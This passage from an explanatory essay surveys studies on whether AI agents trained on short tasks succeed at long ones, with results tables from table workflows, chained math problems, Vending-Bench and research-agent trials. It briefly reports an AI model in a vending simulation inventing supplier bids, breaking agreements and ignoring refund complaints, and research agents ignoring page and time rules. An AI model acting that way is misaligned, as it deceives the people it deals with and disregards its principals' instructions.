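|---|---|---|
| Actions 1–4 | 99% | 98% |
| Actions 5–8 | 75% | 91% |
| Actions 9–12 | 61% | 91% |
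| Actions 13–16 | 53% | 88% |

Step accuracy was nearly perfect over the length the model had practised and fell after that, so the p^H formula with a single value of p would have greatly overestimated its success on long workflows. The model was also bad at recovering from mistakes. At the accuracies in the last column, an agent that never recovered would complete about 25% of 16-action workflows. The model completed 4 of 20 (20%), even though each run allowed 16 wrong calls. It probably kept repeating the same wrong choice.

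### Clutter, hints and position

Nie and colleagues don't claim that the model improved only because it had fewer tables to distract it. To decide which tables to show, they had to look up the correct next action, so the compact view also gave the model a hint. If one recipe uses a visible table and the other uses a hidden one, the model can pick the right recipe without understanding the workflow.

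To test the effect of the hint, they named the tables needed for the next operation in both views. These results are for 20 workflows of 16 actions each, with the same four-action training.

| What the model saw | Correct choices | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| All tables | 67% | 0 of 20 |
| All tables, with the needed ones named | 88% | 7 of 20 |
| The two newest tables | 78% | 0 of 20 |
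| Only the needed tables | 98% | 17 of 20 |
| Only the needed tables, also named | 99% | 19 of 20 |

Naming the needed tables helped, so that hint probably accounts for part of the compact view's benefit. But the model still completed 12 more workflows with the other tables' contents hidden than with them shown.

The amount of text doesn't explain the remaining gap either. When the researchers added eight large, irrelevant tables to eight-action workflows, the average prompt grew from 542 to 2,390 tokens, but the model completed 7 of 20 workflows, compared with 8 without them. When the model saw only the two newest tables, the prompt grew from just 396 tokens in four-action workflows to 430 in 16-action workflows, but completions fell from 19 to 4.

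One possible reason is that no recipe used the added tables, so the model could easily ignore them. In a longer workflow, the recipe did use the older tables, and the model had to work out which operations it had already done. The experiments don't separate this from other explanations, such as the growing list of table names or the larger number of choices.

### Larger models and retries

Larger models also benefited from the compact view. On 16-action workflows, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with no workflow training completed 0 of 20 in the full view and 16 of 20 in the compact one. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model, completed 16 of 20 in the full view and all 20 in the compact one.

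The 27B model succeeded in the full view because it recovered from its mistakes. When the researchers restored the correct tables before each choice, it did not get all 16 choices right in any workflow. In each of its own runs, it made at least one invalid call, and it needed 22.8 calls on average instead of 16. But after a call was rejected, it usually found the right operation, which the smaller model rarely did.

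This supports the idea that error recovery can let agents complete longer tasks without training at that length. Recovery was easy here, since the software reported every error and nothing needed repair. The two models also belong to different generations, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from size. Further copies of the 27B model completed every workflow at the length they had trained on, but the researchers did not test whether a copy trained only on four-action workflows could complete longer ones.

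### Changing the view between training and testing

If a compact view helps so much, developers might want to train models with it too. Nie and colleagues trained models on 16-action workflows in one view and tested them in both. The training used the same workflows and correct actions each time. The table shows completions out of 50, with three training runs for the 1.7B model and one for the 8B model.

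| Training view | Test view | 1.7B model, three runs | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 45, 49, 35 | 50 |
| Full | Compact | 24, 50, 46 | 50 |
| Compact | Full | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Compact | Compact | 50, 50, 50 | 49 |

Models trained in the compact view failed completely in the full one, although the task required the same number of actions. They had learned to do the task only when the relevant information had already been selected for them. Training on both views didn't solve this in a small trial, where the model completed 10 of 10 workflows in the compact view but only 1 of 10 in the full view.

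The compact view's hint might explain this result, so the researchers designed a version without the hint. At each step the agent had to remove rows with negative values if the current table contained any, and sort the table otherwise. Both operations used the same table, so showing only that table gave no hint about which operation to choose. The researchers made pairs of workflows that differed in a single number, which changed the right choice. The 1.7B models trained in the compact view got both workflows right in all 50 pairs when tested in that view, but in only nine pairs when tested in the full view. Models trained in the full view did no better than chance even in that view, so crowded states can prevent learning as well as transfer.

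The researchers also tested recovery by inserting the same invalid call after four correct actions. The 8B model trained in the full view then completed all 50 workflows in both views without another rejected call, though its training contained only correct actions. The model trained in the compact view completed 49 in that view and none in the full view. An agent's ability to continue after an error can therefore depend on how the software presents the situation, even when the error and the number of remaining calls are the same.

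### Science tasks of different lengths

The results were different in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator in which agents do school science tasks such as boiling a substance or growing a plant. When Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on correct solutions in a compact view, what it learned carried over almost completely to the full view. After training, it chose the same action as the reference solution 79% of the time in the compact view and 77% in the full view, up from about 35% before training.

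Completing whole tasks was harder. In a small test, models trained in the compact view completed 6 of 30 runs in that view and 8 of 30 in the full one. Models trained in the full view completed 7 of 30 in the full view and none in the compact one, the reverse of the pattern in the table workflows. The researchers built the two views differently in ScienceWorld, so neither experiment supports a general rule about which view is better for training.

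They also compared training on short solutions with training on solutions of mixed length.

| Length of reference solution | Completed after short-only training | Completed after mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 actions | 26 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 25–40 actions | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| 41–100 actions | 5 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Training only on short tasks transferred somewhat to longer ones, and training on mixed lengths did no better, even on the longest tasks. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long tasks included different kinds of work and the two sets of models also differed in their training material. The mixed-length models agreed with the reference solution at 82% of steps, compared with 70% for the short-only models, yet completed fewer tasks. An agent can choose well when researchers put it in the right state but still fail to reach that state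 by itself.

### Why the Sudoku and table results differ

Kim and colleagues' agents learned from their own attempts, so they practised in positions that their own moves had created, while Nie and colleagues' models learned from correct actions in correct states. This difference in training is unlikely to explain the whole gap in transfer, because the table model did badly even when the researchers restored the correct state before every choice.

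How the two tasks change as they progress probably matters more. A Sudoku board always has 81 cells, and each correct move fills one. After 15 correct moves, a puzzle with 45 empty cells has 30, and the agent may have practised from such a position. As in a reverse curriculum, the short task is the last part of the long one. A table workflow, by contrast, adds a new table with each action, so an agent that has practised only four-action workflows reaches unfamiliar states at the fifth action and never returns to familiar ones.

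The studies also lengthened tasks by different amounts, about one doubling in WisPaper's Sudoku example and two in the table workflows. Even at the first doubling, the table model kept only a quarter of its success in the full view but all of it in the compact view, so the way the state appeared mattered more than the number of steps over this range.

Like the table workflows, software projects accumulate material, including files, decisions and failed attempts. An agent can choose which files to open, so it doesn't have to work with everything in view. But Nie and colleagues could build their compact view only because they knew the correct next action. On a real project, an agent has to find the relevant file among thousands, which may get harder as the project grows. If agents or their software got better at finding what's relevant, skills learned on short tasks could work on much longer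 ones without further training in those skills.

The argument for faster doublings requires transfer to improve as tasks get longer, but neither study tested this. Nie and colleagues had models trained on eight-action workflows but did not test them on 16-action ones. If such a model had kept more than a quarter of its success on the longer workflows, that would have been some evidence that the second doubling is easier than the first.

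Most of the trained models were also small, and the controlled tasks took only tens of steps. Larger models might learn more general methods, but Anil and colleagues found that size alone didn't help when fine-tuning taught a shortcut. Both tasks were easier to study than most long projects because a computer can check every Sudoku digit or table exactly, and the table software rejected invalid calls before they did any damage.

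## Training language-model agents on short tasks first

Developers can train an agent on short tasks and then lengthen the tasks. This worked for robot arms and Atari games, but Kim and colleagues' Sudoku training eventually collapsed when they extended it. For language models, the methods differ mainly in where the longer experience comes from and whether an agent can earn a reward before it can finish a long task.

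### Chaining short problems

Long problems with checkable answers are scarce, so Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, made them by joining short ones, which are plentiful. They took the short problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, and used each answer as a number in the next problem. In their example, a babysitter who charges $12 an hour works for 50 minutes and earns $10. The next problem concerns a wallet that costs ten times that amount. The buyer has half the price, and relatives give her $15 and $30, so she still needs $5. In the last problem, a man sends a five-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model earns a reward only if that final number is correct.

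The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on single problems first, then on chains of two, three, four and five problems, with 200 training steps at each length. The table shows its accuracy after each stage, including on chains longer than any it had been trained on.

| Training so far | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
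|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Single problems | 83.2% | 39.4% | 18.4% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Chains of up to 2 | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Up to 3 | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Up to 4 | 85.5% | 57.1% | 40.1% | 18.2% | 9.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Up to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

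Some of this is zero-shot length transfer. The model's accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.2% before it had trained on any, and training on them added only 0.6 percentage points.

The order of training also helped the model. With the same total computing power, a copy trained only on chains of five, where it rarely earned a reward, solved 1.5% of them, fewer than the untrained model. A copy trained on a mix of all five lengths solved none, and one trained only on single problems solved 3.9%.

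Accuracy on single problems can't explain these results. If the untrained model had been as accurate on each problem in a chain as on single problems, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They represent these skills with a factor that multiplies the accuracy on single problems. For the second problem in a chain, the table implies that this factor rose from 0.51 to 0.79 by the end of training, while accuracy on single problems rose only from 83% to 86%.

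### What each added problem cost

The same table gives a rough idea of how the benefit of training shrank with each extension. At each stage, 200 training steps raised accuracy at the newly added length by 16.8 points for chains of two, 9.2 for three, 2.7 for four and 0.6 for five. The relative gains also fell, from 43% to 6%, even though longer chains take more computing power per step. A larger model might have kept improving for longer.

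Transfer to twice the practised length also weakened.

| Longest chain practised | Accuracy at that length | Accuracy at twice that length | Fraction kept | Fraction kept if every problem were equally likely to go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 39.4% | 47% | 83% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 56% |
| 3 | 37.8% | 3.3% | 9% | 38% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 1.7% | 9% | 18% |

The argument for faster doublings holds only if the fraction kept rises with length. Here it fell, and it was always lower than a constant error rate would give. The last row is uncertain because 1.7% seems to be only about seven chains out of 400, judging by how the scores are rounded.

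Motwani and colleagues also tested whether they could train the model with fewer long chains. They kept the total number of examples the same and trained at each length until accuracy stopped improving. Moderately reducing the share of long chains did not lower accuracy, but the model had to process more text in training. Developers can therefore use more computing power to make up for a shortage of long examples, at least at these lengths.

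### Gains on other tests

Training on chains of easy problems improved results on harder mathematics, including AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. It also improved results on some unrelated tasks, including LongBench-v2 and Hash-hop, which test whether a model can use information spread through a long text.

| Test | Untrained | After single problems | After chains of up to 5 |
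|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| LongBench-v2 | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |
| Hash-hop | 16.0% | 14.8% | 18.7% |

The doubled score on AIME 2024 is a gain of between one and two problems out of 30. Results on geometry and on a task based on the Game of Life got slightly worse. These tests differ from the training chains in subject and difficulty as well as length, so they show that the training helped on some other tasks, but not how much it helps on longer ones.

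### The theory of training cost

Motwani and colleagues also prove that lengthening the chains in stages can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed for training. If a model's success rate falls by a constant factor with each added problem, the number of attempts it needs for a useful training update on full-length chains grows exponentially with their length.

In the staged version, the model moves to the next stage only when it gets the newest problem right often enough. A 50% success rate requires getting each problem right about 93.3% of the time on chains of 10 and about 96.6% on chains of 20. The attempts needed per update then grow only in proportion to the final length, H. If every stage takes the same number of updates, the total attempts across H stages are proportional to H².

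Doubling the length therefore quadruples the number of attempts, as in the blind cliff walk. The proof also assumes that practice on shorter chains can't improve the skills specific to longer ones. It explains how a head start can make training on long chains feasible, but gives no reason to expect each doubling to be easier than the last.

### Lengthening the attempt

Developers can also keep the task the same and gradually give the agent more turns to complete it. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of turns in early training and raises the limit in stages. The agent learns basic skills and easy tasks under the low limit, then has room to explore, plan and reconsider its approach as the limit rises. The paper reports that this makes training less likely to collapse when attempts become long.

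The framework raised the scores of openly available models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, by an average of 33.65 points across web browsing, search, games, household tasks and science. That figure includes all the gains from reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much the staged limits contributed.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used much longer attempts in *KLong*. They trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce published AI research, which means reading a paper, writing code for its method and running the experiments. A judge model scores the code against a detailed list of requirements. A full attempt can take around 12 hours and produces more text than fits in the model's context.

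The researchers first trained the model to imitate thousands of long runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They split each run into overlapping pieces that fit in the model's context window, and began every piece with the task and the part where Claude read the paper. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using time limits of two, four and six hours. The scores are averages over the 20 papers in PaperBench, a test of this kind of work.

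| Training so far | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 | |
| Imitation of split runs | 55.9 | 17.3 |
| Two-hour limit | 57.3 | 1.4 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.7 | 1.4 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 | 3.9 |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from training the agent to imitate long runs, before the staged limits began. After this training, the agent averaged 733 turns per attempt, up from 115. KLong is therefore mainly evidence that training on long examples helps.

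In reinforcement learning, unlike in the chained problems, the last extension brought the largest gain. But with 20 papers, a 40-point change on one of them moves the average by two points, and the gains aren't adjusted for how much training each stage used. The comparison follows the agent from stage to stage, so it also can't show whether starting with a six-hour limit would have worked as well.

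With a time limit, the agent practices the beginning of a long task, whereas robots trained with reverse curricula practiced the end. Practicing the beginning works here because the judge can give points for unfinished code. If only a complete reproduction counted, a two-hour attempt at a 12-hour task would almost always score zero.

### Rewards for unfinished work

Progressive point matching gives a model partial credit even on problems it almost never solves. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) start with one correct solution to each problem and list the intermediate results it establishes. They divide the model's attempt into segments and reward each segment for the listed results it adds.

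If credit depended only on how many of a solution's ten listed results a model reached, a model that reached nine but never finished would score higher than one that found the answer by a shorter route using only two. The method therefore gives full credit for a correct final answer, however the model reached it.

The researchers tested this on artificial mathematics problems whose shortest solutions take 8, 16 or 24 steps. These are the success rates of Qwen3-1.7B after 400 million tokens of training:

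| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial credit for the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Partial credit for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Partial credit for each segment did not help on the shortest problems but helped a lot on the longer ones. After the same amount of training, success still fell as problems got longer, so longer problems still took more training to learn.

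Fu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the difference. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, the strength of the training signal relative to noise falls as p^(n/2) when only the final answer earns credit. At p = 0.8, this ratio falls by about 59% when n rises from 8 to 16, and by about 83% when n rises from 16 to 32. When each segment earns credit, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n under certain conditions. A 1/log n decline would be 25% and then 20% over the same increases in n.

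A harder test used problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 attempts with up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers trained one copy of the model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and another with 8,000, then tested both with 16,000. The copy trained with the shorter limit did as well as or better than the other. This is zero-shot transfer to longer attempts, though the test problems were no longer than the training problems.

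The researchers think the model learned to guess early under the 8,000-token limit because it was under pressure to finish. With only 4,000 tokens, it could not finish at all, so it could earn a reward only by making real progress. They expect that a generous limit would also remove the pressure to finish.

The benefit on unfamiliar problems was smaller. In a separate experiment, the method raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 51.0% to 53.5%, while rewarding only final answers raised it to 56.0%. On HMMT, another competition, the method did better, scoring 37.9% compared with 35.4% for rewarding only final answers. The method also needs a full solution to every training problem and a way to recognise its intermediate results. For ordinary mathematics, the researchers used Google's Gemini models for both. They did not test long software tasks.

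### When attempts are too short

In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) found that a tight limit had the opposite effect. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions by searching the web, and it often reworded the same search many times. One version had a context budget of 128,000 tokens per attempt, and another had 64,000.

| Model | Attempts with a valid answer | Accuracy on XBench, a search test |
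|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 87.6% | 51.1% |
| 64,000-token budget | 67.0% | 22.8% |
| 128,000-token budget | 99.9% | 59.8% |

The model with the smaller budget performed worse after training than before. Its attempts often reached the limit during training, and then its answers became shorter, it searched less, and its rewards fell almost to zero. Only attempts with at least a partly correct answer could earn a positive reward, so unfinished attempts got no credit for useful searches. This is probably why a short limit was harmful here but not in the mathematics experiment, where progress earned credit.

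Both versions used the same questions, so the comparison tests how large a budget an agent needs, not whether skills transfer from short questions to long ones. It also doesn't separate the effect of a small budget in training from its effect in the final test.

Even with the larger budget, the agent was worse at keeping notes in its longest attempts. To save space, the software kept the full text of only the five most recent tool results, so the agent had to rely on its own written reasoning for anything older. Nong and colleagues examined 55 attempts in which a deleted result contained evidence for the answer. The reasoning had preserved that evidence in all 23 attempts with up to 40 tool calls, but in only 21 of the 32 longer ones, so testing only the shorter attempts would have missed the problem.

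### How much long experience is enough

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented recipes, because finding out how many long examples a model needs requires knowing everything it has already seen. The model receives ingredients and has to make a target item, which may require making several intermediate items first. Short tasks take one to five steps, middle-length tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more.

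A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of them in at least one of eight attempts. It solved 0.83% of middle-length tasks and no long ones, although the short tasks included parts of the longer ones. Adding 5% of the available middle-length examples raised success on middle-length tasks to 51.88%.

Extending the model from middle-length to long tasks took more new examples. After training on all the middle-length examples, it solved only 2.71% of long tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised this to 11.46%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.54%. There was almost no zero-shot transfer from short to middle-length tasks or from middle-length to long ones, and the same share of new examples helped much less in the second case. The increase in length was also larger in that case, since long tasks could take up to 20 steps.

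These figures are a poor guide to exactly how much long experience is required. When the researchers added the first 5% of the long examples, the average success rate on middle-length tasks fell from 88% to 42%, even though the model was still trained on all the middle-length examples. The rate returned to 88% when they added half of the long examples. These large swings suggest that another training run could give quite different results.

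Training on long examples also worked better in tests on more realistic tasks. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) modifies existing agent tasks to require more interaction. On one benchmark, this reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate from 86.7% to 28.6%. In all nine comparisons, models trained on examples from the modified tasks did better than models trained on examples from the original tasks. However, the modified tasks were harder as well as longer, so length may not explain the whole benefit.

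### Short practice after long experience

If a model's initial training included long examples, its later training can use short tasks. Men and colleagues started with a model trained on tasks of every length, but with twice as many poor planning patterns as good ones in the training data. They then trained copies of it further on tasks of a single length. Some copies earned a reward only for completing the task, while others learned from a teacher model that assessed every token they wrote. The table gives average success across short, middle-length and long test tasks.

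| Further practice | Reward for completing the task | Feedback from a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Short tasks | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Middle-length tasks | 14.9% | 34.1% |
| Long tasks | 13.6% | 33.8% |

When the model received a reward only at the end of a task, practice helped on short tasks but did slight harm on longer ones, because the model almost never completed them. The length of the practice tasks hardly mattered when the model had a teacher. Its success rate on long test tasks then rose from zero to 4.6% after practice on short tasks and to 5.3% after practice on long ones.

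Practice on short tasks made the model more likely to use the good planning patterns it already knew. The model had learned the recipes and how to combine them before this practice.

In most of these studies, the experience of long tasks came from a source that could already do them. Claude supplied the runs for KLong, Gemini wrote solutions for progressive point matching, and Men and colleagues knew every recipe. For month-long projects that no AI can yet complete, developers have no such model for an agent to imitate, and records of people doing them are scarce.

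Chaining short tasks into long ones avoids this problem because it doesn't require a teacher. But in the GSM8K chains, only one number passes from each problem to the next, while the parts of a software project depend on one another in many more ways. Developers could link one-hour repairs in the same program so that each builds on the last, but someone would still have to design tasks in which those additional dependencies matter.

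## Demands that appear only in long tasks

Linking one-hour repairs together gives an agent practice with long sequences, but it may leave out much of what a long project involves. If some abilities matter only in long work, an agent could become perfect at short tasks without learning them. This is the strongest objection to the argument for faster doublings, because that argument depends on long tasks using mostly the same skills as short ones.

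### Five demands in one project

Suppose an agent spends three months building an appointment system for a group of clinics. On the third day, a receptionist mentions that two clinics share one X-ray machine. This matters only in week seven, when the agent writes the part that books scans, and by then the remark is no longer in its context. The agent had to decide on day three whether to write it down. In a one-hour task, the whole record usually stays in context, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to write down.

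The clinics want fewer missed appointments. The agent works in dozens of sessions, each starting from notes on the one before, and it could easily drift into perfecting the design of the reminder messages.

In week five, the system starts sending reminders, and in week nine the clinics report that more patients are missing appointments. By then the agent has also changed the booking page and the cancellation rules, so it has to work out which change caused the increase.

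The director also asked for a system that older patients would find easy to use. The agent can't learn what that means from an automated test, so it has to ask.

Finally, after three weeks of work, the agent has a program that predicts who will miss an appointment, but the program works badly. The agent has to judge whether to fix it, start again with another method or drop the idea.

Length itself requires an agent to choose what to remember, keep to its goal between sessions and learn from results that arrive late. Vague requests and approaches that may not work are common in long projects, but they can also occur in tasks that take an hour. Developers could use short tasks to train agents to handle them, if they had a way to score the results.

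### Memory and staying on course

The best-known test of whether agents can stay on course over a long task uses work that is easy on any single day. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. It saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep permanent notes and search them. Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person did the same job for five hours.

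| | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model earned more than the person on average, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Most of these failures began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of the expected date, tried to stock the machine too early, and misunderstood the error message. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. It could have solved the problem by checking the stock again later.

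An agent can make that first mistake in its first week, and this run lasted only about 18 simulated days. The failure looks more like poor error recovery than a demand that appears only after months.

Backlund and Petersson also argue that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. Across nine models, the day when sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day when the context filled up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But this figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and would have filled its context only on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. That doesn't prove that memory limits caused the breakdowns, because a model that does more each day fills its context and uses up its 2,000 messages sooner.

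In their other, more informative test, the researchers ran GPT-4o mini with contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with the larger ones, so more context did not solve this model's problem, although five runs per setting is a small sample.

Agents have since become much better at this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the test that lasts a simulated year and adds complications such as adversarial suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a record average balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in a year-long contest between models. The amounts aren't comparable with those from the 2025 test because the rules differ, but this model clearly did not lose track of its business after a few weeks.

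However, it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models and showed none of the deceptive behaviour seen in recent ones. A higher score may therefore partly reflect how readily a model cheats to make money, as well as how long it can stay on task.

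Business simulations also involve late feedback. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. But the final balance doesn't show whether the agent ever traced a bad month back to an order it placed weeks earlier. To test that ability, researchers would have to plant a bad decision early in the run and check whether the agent later identified it.

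### What agents gain from extra time

An agent that can learn from its own work should benefit from having more time, but early evidence suggested that people benefited more than AI agents did. RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, consists of seven machine-learning problems on which a solver can keep improving a score. Lifland and Jurkovic use five of the problems and report a median human score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Backlund and Petersson cite METR's conclusion that language models gained far less than people from having more time.

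Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *UltraHorizon* that extra steps didn't reliably help on tasks where an agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one, the agent moves around a grid and works out how each of five letters affects its score or energy. In another, it breeds imaginary organisms to learn how they inherit traits. They varied the number of steps for one model, GLM-4.5, and ran each setting 32 times. On the grid, the model's score peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. On the breeding task, it did best with 25 steps, the fewest they tried.

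The 33 human participants averaged 26.5 points on these tasks, and the best of five models averaged 14.3. The human scores on the three separate tasks average 32.6, so the overall figure of 26.5 may be weighted, but both figures are well above the best model's average.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of length by varying the number of hidden rules on the grid, and they set no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore. Each rule was worth 20 points. The last row of the table converts their percentages back into points.

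| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the available points | 34.4% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Points earned | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

GLM-4.5's points suggest a different reading from the researchers' conclusion that the length of the task, rather than the difficulty of each rule, could be the main obstacle. The model earned the same 5.6 points with two rules as with five, so its percentage fell over that range only because more points were available. It seems to have found one rule in some runs and almost never a second. This weakness was already there with two rules and did not get worse as more were added. Even in the shortest version, the model earned only about a third of the points.

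Luo and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, and they still report in the abstract that people score much higher. But the models tested in the 2025 version are now old, so its results can't show how current agents would do.

### Judging which work deserves the time

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on work that calls for judgement. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for graphics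 processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those hypotheses. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after weak tests. It had about 110 hours left, but it wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist.

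Feedback did not make the agents change course. They could send drafts to a separate copy of the model for review, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, which used different software. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It also failed to produce anything new.

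Some of these failures seem to come from the length of the task. The agents acknowledged rules about page limits and exploration time early on but later ignored them, which the researchers attribute to information lost when the software compressed the agents' history. But developers could use a ten-minute exercise, rather than a six-day project, to teach an agent that six failed attempts do not prove something impossible.

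The lack of a clear measure of success may also have limited the agent. In an earlier experiment by members of the same group, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. Kirgis and colleagues also list long research tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as making a small language model train faster. In those tasks, a computer scores every attempt, so an agent can tell whether another day of work has helped. None of these studies repeats RE-Bench's comparison of people and agents at several time limits, so they don't show whether people still gain more from extra time.

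Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the organisers have also said that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon. The reviews were not borderline, though, and the second model failed in much the same ways.

### Separate gaps in the AI 2027 forecast

Forecasters who expect skills to carry over don't assume that a long time horizon is enough to make an AI a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic used one method that extends METR's trend and another that adds up the gaps between good benchmark scores and a superhuman coder. Lifland gives the second method significantly more weight.

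It includes time for agents to become able to complete month-long projects with clear instructions, automated tests and at most 20,000 lines of code in the files they change. It then adds time for other gaps. The table gives the time added for three of these gaps, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate, with 80% ranges in brackets. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

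| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| No tests provided and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |

Simply adding the medians gives about 10 months for Lifland, 7 for Jurkovic and 31 for FutureSearch. The two FutureSearch forecasters expected the increase in task length itself to take only about 13 months, so they saw these gaps as the larger obstacle.

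The lower estimates depend partly on the disputed assumption that skills transfer. Lifland thinks an agent able to complete month-long projects would already have most of the skills for larger codebases and parallel projects. He counts the larger codebases as roughly two doublings of task length, at three months each, and then halves the total.

Jurkovic compared METR's tidier tasks with its messier ones, which have less clear feedback. On tasks of under an hour, the best agents' success rate on messy tasks was 15 months behind their rate on tidy ones. On longer tasks, it was seven months behind. This might mean that missing feedback matters less in longer work, but the best success rate on the long, messy tasks was only about 10%, which is too low to support much of a conclusion.

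FutureSearch expected a larger gap because agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs about three times. Agents that rely so heavily on a score may struggle without one, as the two research projects later suggested.

### A week's trial and years of work

The comparison with hiring relies on a correlation between abilities. Suppose a job requires both good programming and good judgement about what to work on, but a week's trial tests only the programming. If 90% of the people who pass also have good judgement, most of them will do well in the job. But if only 10% of the AI systems that pass have it, passing is little evidence that a system will do well.

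AI systems already pass many tests and work trials for jobs they can't do, so these results evidently predict job performance less well for them than for people. In the research projects, for example, someone who had watched only the first few hours would have seen competent engineering and sensible hypotheses, and might well have hired the agent.

Even so, AI systems might fail at jobs because real work is messier than a trial, rather than because it lasts longer. If an AI could handle messy work, it might do just as well in its fiftieth week as in its first. To tell which explanation is right, an employer would have to compare the AI's first week of real work with later weeks. If it did well at first and then declined, length would be the more likely cause.

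### Notes, feedback and demands learned once

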